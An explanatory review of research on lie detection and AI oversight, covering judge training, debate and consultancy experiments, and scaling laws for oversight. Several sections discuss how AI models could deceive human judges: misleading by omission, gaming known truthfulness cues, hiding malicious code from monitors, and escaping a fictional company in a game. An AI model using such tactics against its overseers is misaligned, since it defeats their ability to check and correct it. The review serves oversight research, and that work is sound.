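Training people to read faces has done worse. Micro-expressions are very brief facial movements that supposedly reveal hidden emotions, and a commercial training tool teaches people to recognise them. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 people to this tool, bogus training or no training, then showed each person five videos. The tool didn't help, and overall accuracy was slightly below 50%. With about 150 judgments per group, the experiment might not have detected a gain of four points, but it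 would probably have detected a gain of 20. Zloteanu et al. (2020) also found that training in recognising emotions made no difference to people's judgments.

### Does it help to know the right cues?

The most successful courses taught people to examine the content of a statement. Their average effect was 0.65, or about eight points, compared with 0.28 for courses on body language and voice. Truthful accounts tend to include more details, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting something. These differences are modest but larger than most differences in behaviour.

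Knowing such cues may not help people much in detecting lies. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars or truth-tellers were more likely to show each of 17 verbal cues. They then had the participants judge eight accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. On average, participants were right about only 5.5 of the 17 cues. For example, 60% thought liars correct themselves more often, but research suggests the opposite.

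People with more accurate beliefs found true accounts slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but the accuracy of their beliefs was unrelated to how credible they found the lies (0.01). When participants had to call each account true or false, neither relationship was statistically significant. Reading a transcript instead of watching a video made no difference.

Bogaard and colleagues suggest that most known verbal cues are signs of truthfulness. A judge who knows them can recognise a typical true account, but lies vary too much for the absence of these cues to indicate deception. The result fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that weak cues limit accuracy more than wrong beliefs do. The study didn't test training, though, because nobody taught the participants anything, and few of them knew much about the cues.

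These cues also work better for some kinds of lie than others. In *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015), the criteria are used to distinguish accounts of real experiences from invented ones, for example in cases of alleged sexual abuse. A remembered account has details and gaps that an invented one may lack. But a consultant arguing about a document isn't remembering an event, whether honest or lying, and neither is a language model. An honest model has no particular reason to correct itself more often than a dishonest one. The most effective kind of cue training may therefore be of little help to judges of AI systems.

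Telling people whether they were right doesn't seem to make them much better judges. The average effect was 0.19 in four experiments, and one of them accounted for most of it. Hauch and colleagues think the effect was small because the judges learned only that they had made a mistake, not what it was. The New York debate judges had better feedback, since they could reread the arguments and discuss what had gone wrong.

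### Teaching people to ask questions

Interviewers can do more than watch for signs of lying, because their questions can make a liar's story fall apart. The strategic use of evidence is a method for interviewing a suspect when the interviewer already has some evidence and the suspect doesn't know what it is. The briefcase experiment used an early form of this idea. The method has four steps:

1. The interviewer keeps the evidence back and asks for a free account of what happened.
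2. The interviewer asks more specific questions that give the suspect a chance to mention or deny whatever the evidence shows.
3. The interviewer reveals the evidence gradually, starting with a vague version from an unnamed source and ending with a precise version from a strong one.
4. The interviewer compares the suspect's answers with the evidence and with each other.

Suppose that a camera recorded a suspect at a railway station. The interviewer can present this fact in four ways.

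| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source | "We have information that you were in the city centre." | "We have information that you were at the station." |
| Strong source | "A camera recorded you in the city centre." | "A camera recorded you at the station." |

An innocent suspect will often have mentioned the station already. A guilty one may have left it out or denied it, and must then either contradict the evidence or change the story.

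Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use*, tested whether people could learn this method by practising on AI. They randomly assigned 78 Chinese adults without professional training to three groups. The first received no training. The second spent about 20 minutes on written and video instructions. The third received the same instructions, then questioned two AI suspects, one about a terrorist plot and the other about a theft. Both suspects were lying, and the trainees received feedback after each interview.

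Each trainee then had up to ten minutes to question a real person by video about a bag of explosives at a railway station. In the story, every suspect had left a bag there, but half had planted the explosives and the others had forgotten an ordinary bag. The interviewers had three pieces of evidence about each suspect's movements. Interviewers could earn a bonus for judging correctly, and suspects could earn one for convincing them.

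Li and colleagues report accuracy overall and for truthful suspects, from which the figures for liars follow.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Liars recognised | Truth-tellers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| Instructions | 62% | 77% | 46% |
| Instructions and AI practice | 88% | 77% | 100% |

The training made people less suspicious. Untrained interviewers thought most suspects were guilty, perhaps because the evidence looked incriminating even for the innocent ones. Those who had practised on AI recognised every innocent suspect, but they caught no more liars than those who had only read the instructions. Recognising innocent people would be valuable where most statements are true and false alarms are common, but the result isn't evidence that practice helps people catch skilled liars.

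It isn't clear why the practice worked. Liars contradicted the evidence about 4.5 times per interview in both trained groups, compared with 1.5 times in the untrained group, so the instructions alone were enough to produce the increase. The practice group didn't use gradual disclosure any more often than the instructions group. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI suspects showed trainees clearly how a liar behaves, so trainees could easily recognise honest suspects, who behaved differently.

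This explanation is also a reason for caution, because the AI suspects followed simple rules, such as denying everything until the interviewer produced strong evidence. A liar who behaved differently might look innocent. The groups were also small, with 13 liars and 13 truth-tellers in each. Recognising 13 out of 13 innocent people is compatible with a true rate of about 75%, and the overall difference between the two trained groups just missed statistical significance. The practice group also had about half an hour more training, which could explain some of its advantage.

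The method doesn't fit consultancy as it stands, because the consultant has all the evidence and the judge has none. A supervisor could gain an advantage by reading a few pages of the source without telling the AI which ones. In the ferry example, a judge who had secretly read that the ship ran aground twice could ask why the crew refused to sail. If the consultant answered that it was only about pay, the judge could recognise the lie.

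A judge who has secretly read part of the logbook is more likely to catch a consultant who makes more false statements. If the judge has read a tenth of it and the consultant makes five false statements about different pages, there is a 41% chance that at least one contradicts a page the judge has read. With one false statement, the chance is 10%. The New York consultants mostly misled their judges by leaving things out, which doesn't contradict anything until the judge asks the right question.

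### Were some debate judges better than others?

The two best judges in the New York experiment were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right in each debate, two judges chosen in advance would manage this with a probability of

0.84³⁶ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. But Michael and colleagues identified these two after seeing the results, and someone has to come first even when everyone is equally good.

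If eight or nine equally good judges had shared the 154 debates, with about 18 each, the chance that at least two of them would be right every time would be about 5%. This estimate is rough because the real debates weren't divided evenly, but it makes the perfect record much less surprising. Michael and colleagues also report that the top half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. That could mean little for judges with few debates, because someone who judged four would have an even chance of getting them all right.

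Even so, real differences in skill are more plausible among debate judges than among people doing ordinary lie detection. A debate judge has to follow an argument, notice an unanswered point and ask for the missing quotation, and people differ in how well they read and reason. The obvious test would be to give the two best judges a new set of debates. If they were right in 95% of them, selecting judges could help more than any of the courses in the lie-detection studies.

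Nobody in the New York study randomly assigned some judges to training, so it doesn't show whether the skill is teachable either.

### Simple rules for judges

Rules may be easier to teach than judgment. A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the human debates came after only one round, before either side could reply to the other. Another 8% came right after the judge switched sides. Michael and colleagues propose that judges always wait at least one more round in both situations.

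Together these cases make up about 8 of the 24 errors. If the rule had corrected all of them, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The true gain would probably be smaller, since another round doesn't guarantee that the honest debater will make the right point or that the judge will notice it.

The error counts also leave out the debates in which judges stopped early and were right. If 40 debates had ended after one round, six errors would mean those judges were right 85% of the time, no worse than average. Another round could also have turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones by giving the liar a second chance. The rule makes sense because a reply is the main advantage of debate, but only an experiment that imposed it on some judges and not others could show how much it helps.

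Another rule would be to vote against anyone caught lying. The New York judges received no such instruction, but usually did so anyway. The rule works well if only dishonest debaters make false statements, but honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In some debates, the dishonest side also convinced the judge that the honest side had lied, and a strict rule would make that strategy more rewarding. Michael and colleagues expect the rule to become more useful as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters should then make fewer mistakes.

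Judges could also limit their confidence. Those who were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate were right only 88% of the time. If they had all reported 99%, their average score under the experiment's scoring rule would have been about −0.81, before the penalty for extra rounds. Reporting 90% instead would have raised it to −0.53 without changing any verdicts. This wouldn't catch more lies, but it would help a developer see which verdicts need another check. Below 90%, judges in human debates tended to be underconfident, so a general instruction to be more cautious could make their confidence less accurate.

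### What if the deceiver knows what judges learn?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from liars who didn't know what the judges had learned. DeTurck and Miller found in 1990 that training still helped judges detect people who had rehearsed their lies, which is encouraging. But rehearsing a lie is different from designing it to fool a judge who looks for particular signs.

A list of cues is easy to defeat once the liar knows it. If judges have learned that truthful people give more details and correct themselves, a liar can add some details and a correction. This takes a person some effort, but a language model can do it easily. Judges might then believe the lie more often than they would have without the training. Teaching every judge the same list also leads them to make the same systematic errors, which a trained deceiver can exploit. The AI wouldn't need to see the list, because training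 against these judges would reward whatever they believed.

The strategic use of evidence is harder to defeat, since the suspect has to guess what the interviewer knows. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, a well-informed liar could have countered it simply by telling the innocent suspect's story. The liar could have admitted everything the evidence showed, including leaving the bag at the station, and claimed to have forgotten the bag there. None of the three pieces of evidence would have contradicted this. Interviewers also used gradual disclosure less when suspects were more forthcoming, because there was less to confront them with.

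The method would still restrict such a liar, even if the judge never caught a lie. A consultant that knows the judge may have read any page can't safely make false statements about any of them, so it has to mislead the judge through emphasis and interpretation instead.

The rule about waiting for another round doesn't depend on secrecy. A dishonest debater who knows the rule can save the best lie for when the judge seems ready to decide, but if the lie changes the judge's mind, the opponent still gets to answer it. A consultancy has no opponent, so the extra round only gives the dishonest consultant another turn.

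## How large is the underestimate, and how can experiments measure it?

If AI's advantage over people in a quiz carried over to the New York experiment, dishonest consultants there would have fooled judges about 51% of the time instead of 40%. The 51% figure is only an illustration. Other published results would put it anywhere from 47% to 70%, and none of those results comes from a test in which skilled human liars and a recent AI model faced the same judges.

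### A worked correction

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people chose the wrong answer 45.67% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.36% of the time when a paid human did. The correction uses odds, because adding percentage points could push a high success rate above 100%. Claude's odds of misleading someone were higher than a human's by a factor of

(0.4567 ÷ 0.5433) ÷ (0.3536 ÷ 0.6464) ≈ 1.54

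Dishonest consultants in New York succeeded 40% of the time, which is odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 1.54 gives 1.02, or about 51%.

Claude was also more convincing when it argued for right answers, but by a factor of only 1.36. With that advantage, judges would believe honest consultants about 91% of the time instead of 88%. If half the consultants are honest, average accuracy becomes

(91% + 49%) ÷ 2 = 70%

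Liars would therefore succeed 11 percentage points more often, while average accuracy would fall by only four points, from 74% to 70%. The next table shows the same calculation with other AI models.

| AI model compared with people | Factor for lies | Factor for truths | Lies that would succeed in New York | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual result) | 1 | 1 | 40% | 74% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 47% | 72% |
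| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.54 | 1.36 | 51% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 3.46 | 1.91 | 70% | 62% |

The GPT-5 figures come from the experiment by Jones and colleagues in which advisers tried to talk people out of answers they were confident about. The choice of study greatly affects the estimate.

Chance also makes these figures uncertain. The quiz's margin of error allows anything from 46% to 55% in the Claude row. The 40% from New York is even less certain, because it comes from roughly 48 dishonest consultancies. If the true rate there was 26%, the corrected figure would be 35%, and if it was 54%, the corrected figure would be 64%.

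### What could make the correction larger or smaller?

The quiz's human liars were amateurs who wrote about 14 words per question. The New York debaters were presumably better, so an AI's lead over them should be smaller. In 2023, GPT-4's odds of fooling a judge were less than a quarter of the human consultants' odds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that AI persuades mainly by writing more, in which case character limits would also reduce its lead. Both models in the quiz became less convincing with each question, so judges who worked with the same AI for months might learn to resist it.

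On the other hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and nobody had trained it to win by deceiving people. The quiz also didn't test the skill that mattered most in New York, which was deciding what to leave out. A model that has the whole story in its context might be much better at this than a student who read it once, but we can't infer that from a factor measured on a trivia quiz.

In a debate, the size of the underestimate also depends on how much the honest debater improves. Judges were right in 84% of the New York debates, which is odds of 5.25 to 1. If only the dishonest debater gained Claude's advantage, accuracy would fall to 77%. If the honest debater also gained the smaller advantage that Claude had with right answers, accuracy would fall only to 82%.

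### Where a better liar has the most to gain

When half of all statements are true, judges' accuracy depends only on the gap between how often they believe truths and how often they believe lies:

average accuracy = 50% + (truths believed − lies believed) ÷ 2

In ordinary lie-detection experiments, judges believe truths eight percentage points more often than lies. A perfect liar, whose lies were exactly as believable as truths, would close that gap, but judges' accuracy would fall only from 54% to 50%, which is chance. In the New York consultancies the gap was 48 points, so the same liar could lower accuracy by 24 points. In the debates, accuracy would fall by 34 points if judges could do no better than guess.

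The lie-detection experiments therefore can't overstate accuracy by much, at least for judges who have only a short statement to go on. In oversight experiments, the better the judges did, the further a skilled deceiver could lower their accuracy. Whether that would happen depends on why the judges did well. If they did well because the liars were clumsy, a better liar would remove the advantage. If a verified quotation contradicted the lie, as in the debate about who owned an asteroid, extra skill may not help.

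Judges can do worse than guess, so the floor offers limited protection. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, only 41.3% of the judges were right before they read a debate. The floor also doesn't limit how often lies succeed. Judges who believed everything would be right half the time, even though every lie would succeed.

Moderate improvements matter less where lies almost always fail. A factor of 1.54 raises a success rate of 5% only to 7.5%.

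### Would an experiment include an exceptional liar?

If one person in 100 is an exceptional liar, a random group of 19 people, the number of New York participants, has only about a 17% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 300 people.

The researcher might also fail to notice an exceptional liar. If 19 people shared 48 dishonest consultancies, each would do two or three. If one of them fooled judges 80% of the time and the rest 40%, the group's average would rise only to 42%. A perfect record in three attempts wouldn't identify that person either, because among 19 ordinary liars who each succeed 40% of the time, there is about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed all three times.

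Levine et al. (2022) studied how many liars an experiment needs. They simulated experiments by repeatedly drawing random sets of judges and senders from their 19,348 recorded judgments, and measured how much the results varied. With 500 judgments in total, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2 points when 500 judges assessed one sender, and 3.2 points when one judge assessed 500 senders. To keep accuracy within ten points of the true average, they suggest at least 20 senders and 50 judges. They advise against experiments with fewer than 200 judgments and recommend at least 500. The New York study had 96 judgments, one for each human consultancy.

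This advice is meant to produce a stable average, not to find a rare deceiver. Twenty randomly chosen senders are hardly more likely to include one than New York's 19 participants were.

A tournament can find skilled people with less testing than giving everyone a long test. Before their main experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,154 people compete over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to continue. An oversight experiment could do the same with lies. Suppose 300 people each tell 20 lies, and those who succeed at least 13 times advance. About 97% of people with a true success rate of 80% would advance, but so would 2% of ordinary people with a true rate of 40%, or about six people, so the finalists would need a second test.

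Searching for exceptional deceivers may not be worthwhile if they are only slightly better than everyone else. In the persuasion experiments, people in the same group differed very little in how persuasive they were, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points of opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new recruit from any group would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. If the same holds for lying, an AI model would be a better source of skilled deception than any tournament.

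But that estimate assumes ability follows a bell curve, which could be wrong for the rare people who matter here. The tournament winners also moved opinion 2.5 points more than random people did, but choosing the top tenth from a group with such a small spread should add at most about 1.2 points. The winners' better pay and extra practice may explain the rest, or the true spread may be larger.

### Report lies and truths separately

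The worked correction shows why experimenters should report dishonest cases separately. Most of the liars' gain disappears from the average, mainly because only half the consultants lie. The liars' extra 11 points lower the average by about 5.5, and judges' greater belief in honest consultants offsets about 1.5 of those points.

Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy because it rewards a judge who gives the same verdict every time. They looked at the two kinds of error separately instead. In the three pairings where a critic helped, it reduced the judges' acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rejections of correct solutions stayed about the same. The distinction matters in training because accepting a wrong solution teaches a model that bad reasoning works, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

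Experiments should also compare judges with someone who accepts whatever the AI recommends. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, so anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

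Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the first sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy would fail against a model that lied about whatever people didn't know.

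Separate reporting requires more dishonest cases than most studies have. An experiment would need about 320 dishonest consultancies with each kind of deceiver to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful lies from 40% to 51%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 70% would take about 42 with each kind.

### Vary the deceiver's skill

Testing deceivers at several skill levels can show whether oversight gets worse as they improve. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a test with four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model as deceptive agents and the same four as judges, making 16 pairs. Each judge assessed 200 deceptive and 200 honest records of each agent's work. The judges were less accurate with larger agents because those agents produced more convincing fake files and explanations.

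Researchers can also vary one model's advantage directly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write at human speed and length, it became 4.2 points less persuasive. An oversight experiment could set limits of 50, 100, 200 and 300 words and plot how often the AI's lies succeed at each. This would show whether a result from human debaters applies to an AI that writes much more than they did. The strongest deceiver tested should be the best available, preferably a model whose developers have removed its tendency to avoid lying.

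Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated the skill of both sides. AI models played four games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard":

- In Mafia, one player secretly eliminates the others, who try to work out who it is.
- In debate, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
- In the code game, the Houdini hides a malicious change in a program and the Guard looks for it.
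- In the escape game, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

Each model received an Elo rating for each role in each game. If the Houdini's rating is *H* and the Guard's is *G*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, Claude's advantage over the amateurs in the quiz was about 75 points, and GPT-5's was about 215. An extra 400 points would raise a liar's success rate from 40% to 87%.

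Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off.

In debate and the escape game, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, models improved in both roles as they became more capable, but faster as Guards. Houdinis improved faster than Guards only in the code game, because more of their malicious changes worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working malicious change when a more capable model had written it. This is evidence against the idea that general ability automatically brings skill at deception.

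Engels and colleagues also calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next, and oversight succeeds only if every step does. Two steps that each succeed 80% of the time give the chain a 64% chance of success. For a final model 400 general points above the first overseer, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game.

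### Why these trends are hard to extend

The models in these experiments covered a range of only 274 general points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The predictions for a 400-point gap therefore assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data. They also assume that the steps in a chain are independent.

A judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while a random player almost never wins the other games, so the 51.7% for debate is worse than it looks beside the other figures. More capable debaters argued both sides, so their improvements may have cancelled out, and the flat line for debaters doesn't show that persuasiveness is harmless. A strong liar facing a weaker opponent could do much better. The debates also used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and on one collection judges barely improved with general ability.

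All of the players, including the judges, were AI models, and the deceivers were following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues suggest that testing models trained to work against their overseers would be more realistic, but they couldn't train many of the models they used because those were proprietary. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect what people like in an answer rather than general ability.

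### Is judge accuracy the right measure?

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that researchers shouldn't evaluate oversight methods by judge accuracy. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score just as high while providing no oversight.

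Their alternative measures how much better a model does by telling the truth. If the judge gives a probability of *p*(true) to a model's answer when it argues for the truth, and *p*(false) to its answer when it argues for something false, the score is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this is about 0.29. For OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is 0, which correctly shows that the model gains nothing by being honest.

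A rough version of the measure for New York uses the share of judges who believed a consultant instead of the probabilities they gave. It falls from 0.79 with the actual figures to 0.59 after the Claude correction, a drop of about a quarter, while average accuracy falls by only about a twentieth.

But an oversight method can score well on the incentive it gives a model to be honest even if its judges miss most lies. If judges believed 95% of truths and 80% of lies, a model would still do better by being honest. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer also needs to know how often judges believe lies.

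Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried a version of the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Three models more capable than the judge argued for the answers, and two of them did so both with and without a calculator. On a scale where 2 is perfect, debate scored about 1.4, the judge working alone 1.2, and consultancy 0.3 to 0.4. Talking to a consultant apparently made this judge easier to manipulate.

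They also found that debate rewarded honesty more when the debaters were more capable, and suggest that this may continue as models improve. The trend is weak evidence because it comes from only five kinds of debater, and part of it probably results from how the scores are calculated. When both sides speak at once, the honesty score and the ability score both depend only on the judge's probabilities. If the judge's probability for the truth rises from 70% to 90%, then with the weights used for the published results, the honesty score rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and the ability score from −0.43 to −0.29. Both would rise even if the problems had simply become easier. A separate test of the debaters' ability, such as a tournament on other questions, would avoid this.

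### Report the worst case

An average score can look safe even when a few lies fool almost everyone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues left worst-case scores to future work, although a single piece of malicious code that gets past a check could let a model escape.

Researchers could report the most successful liar and the most successful lie, but in a small experiment the top results are probably due partly to luck. They should therefore select the liar or lie with one group of judges and measure its success with another.

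Statistical forecasts can extend this to lies that nobody has tried yet. Suppose 99.9% of a model's lies each fool fewer than nine judges in ten. If the model tells 1,000 lies, the chance that at least one does better is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this reasoning to predict harmful responses. The method used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests and closely predicted the chance of a very bad response somewhere in the other 70%. Small samples make such forecasts less accurate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), predictions of the worst result among 10,000 requests had an average error of 2.15 on a logarithmic scale with 100 test requests and 1.29 with 1,000.

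Testing lies this way would be expensive, because many people would have to judge each one. The forecast also assumes that future lies resemble the tested ones, but a deceiver that searches for a judge's weaknesses, as a trained debater does, won't choose its lies at random.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on limits to how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person would carry out the check incorrectly, without requiring a sample of deceivers. If the limits are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time, however persuasive its author is. This works only if someone can establish the limits. A skilled deceiver might look for claims that a check handles worst, or distract the person carrying it out, so experiments to measure the limits would need skilled deceivers too.
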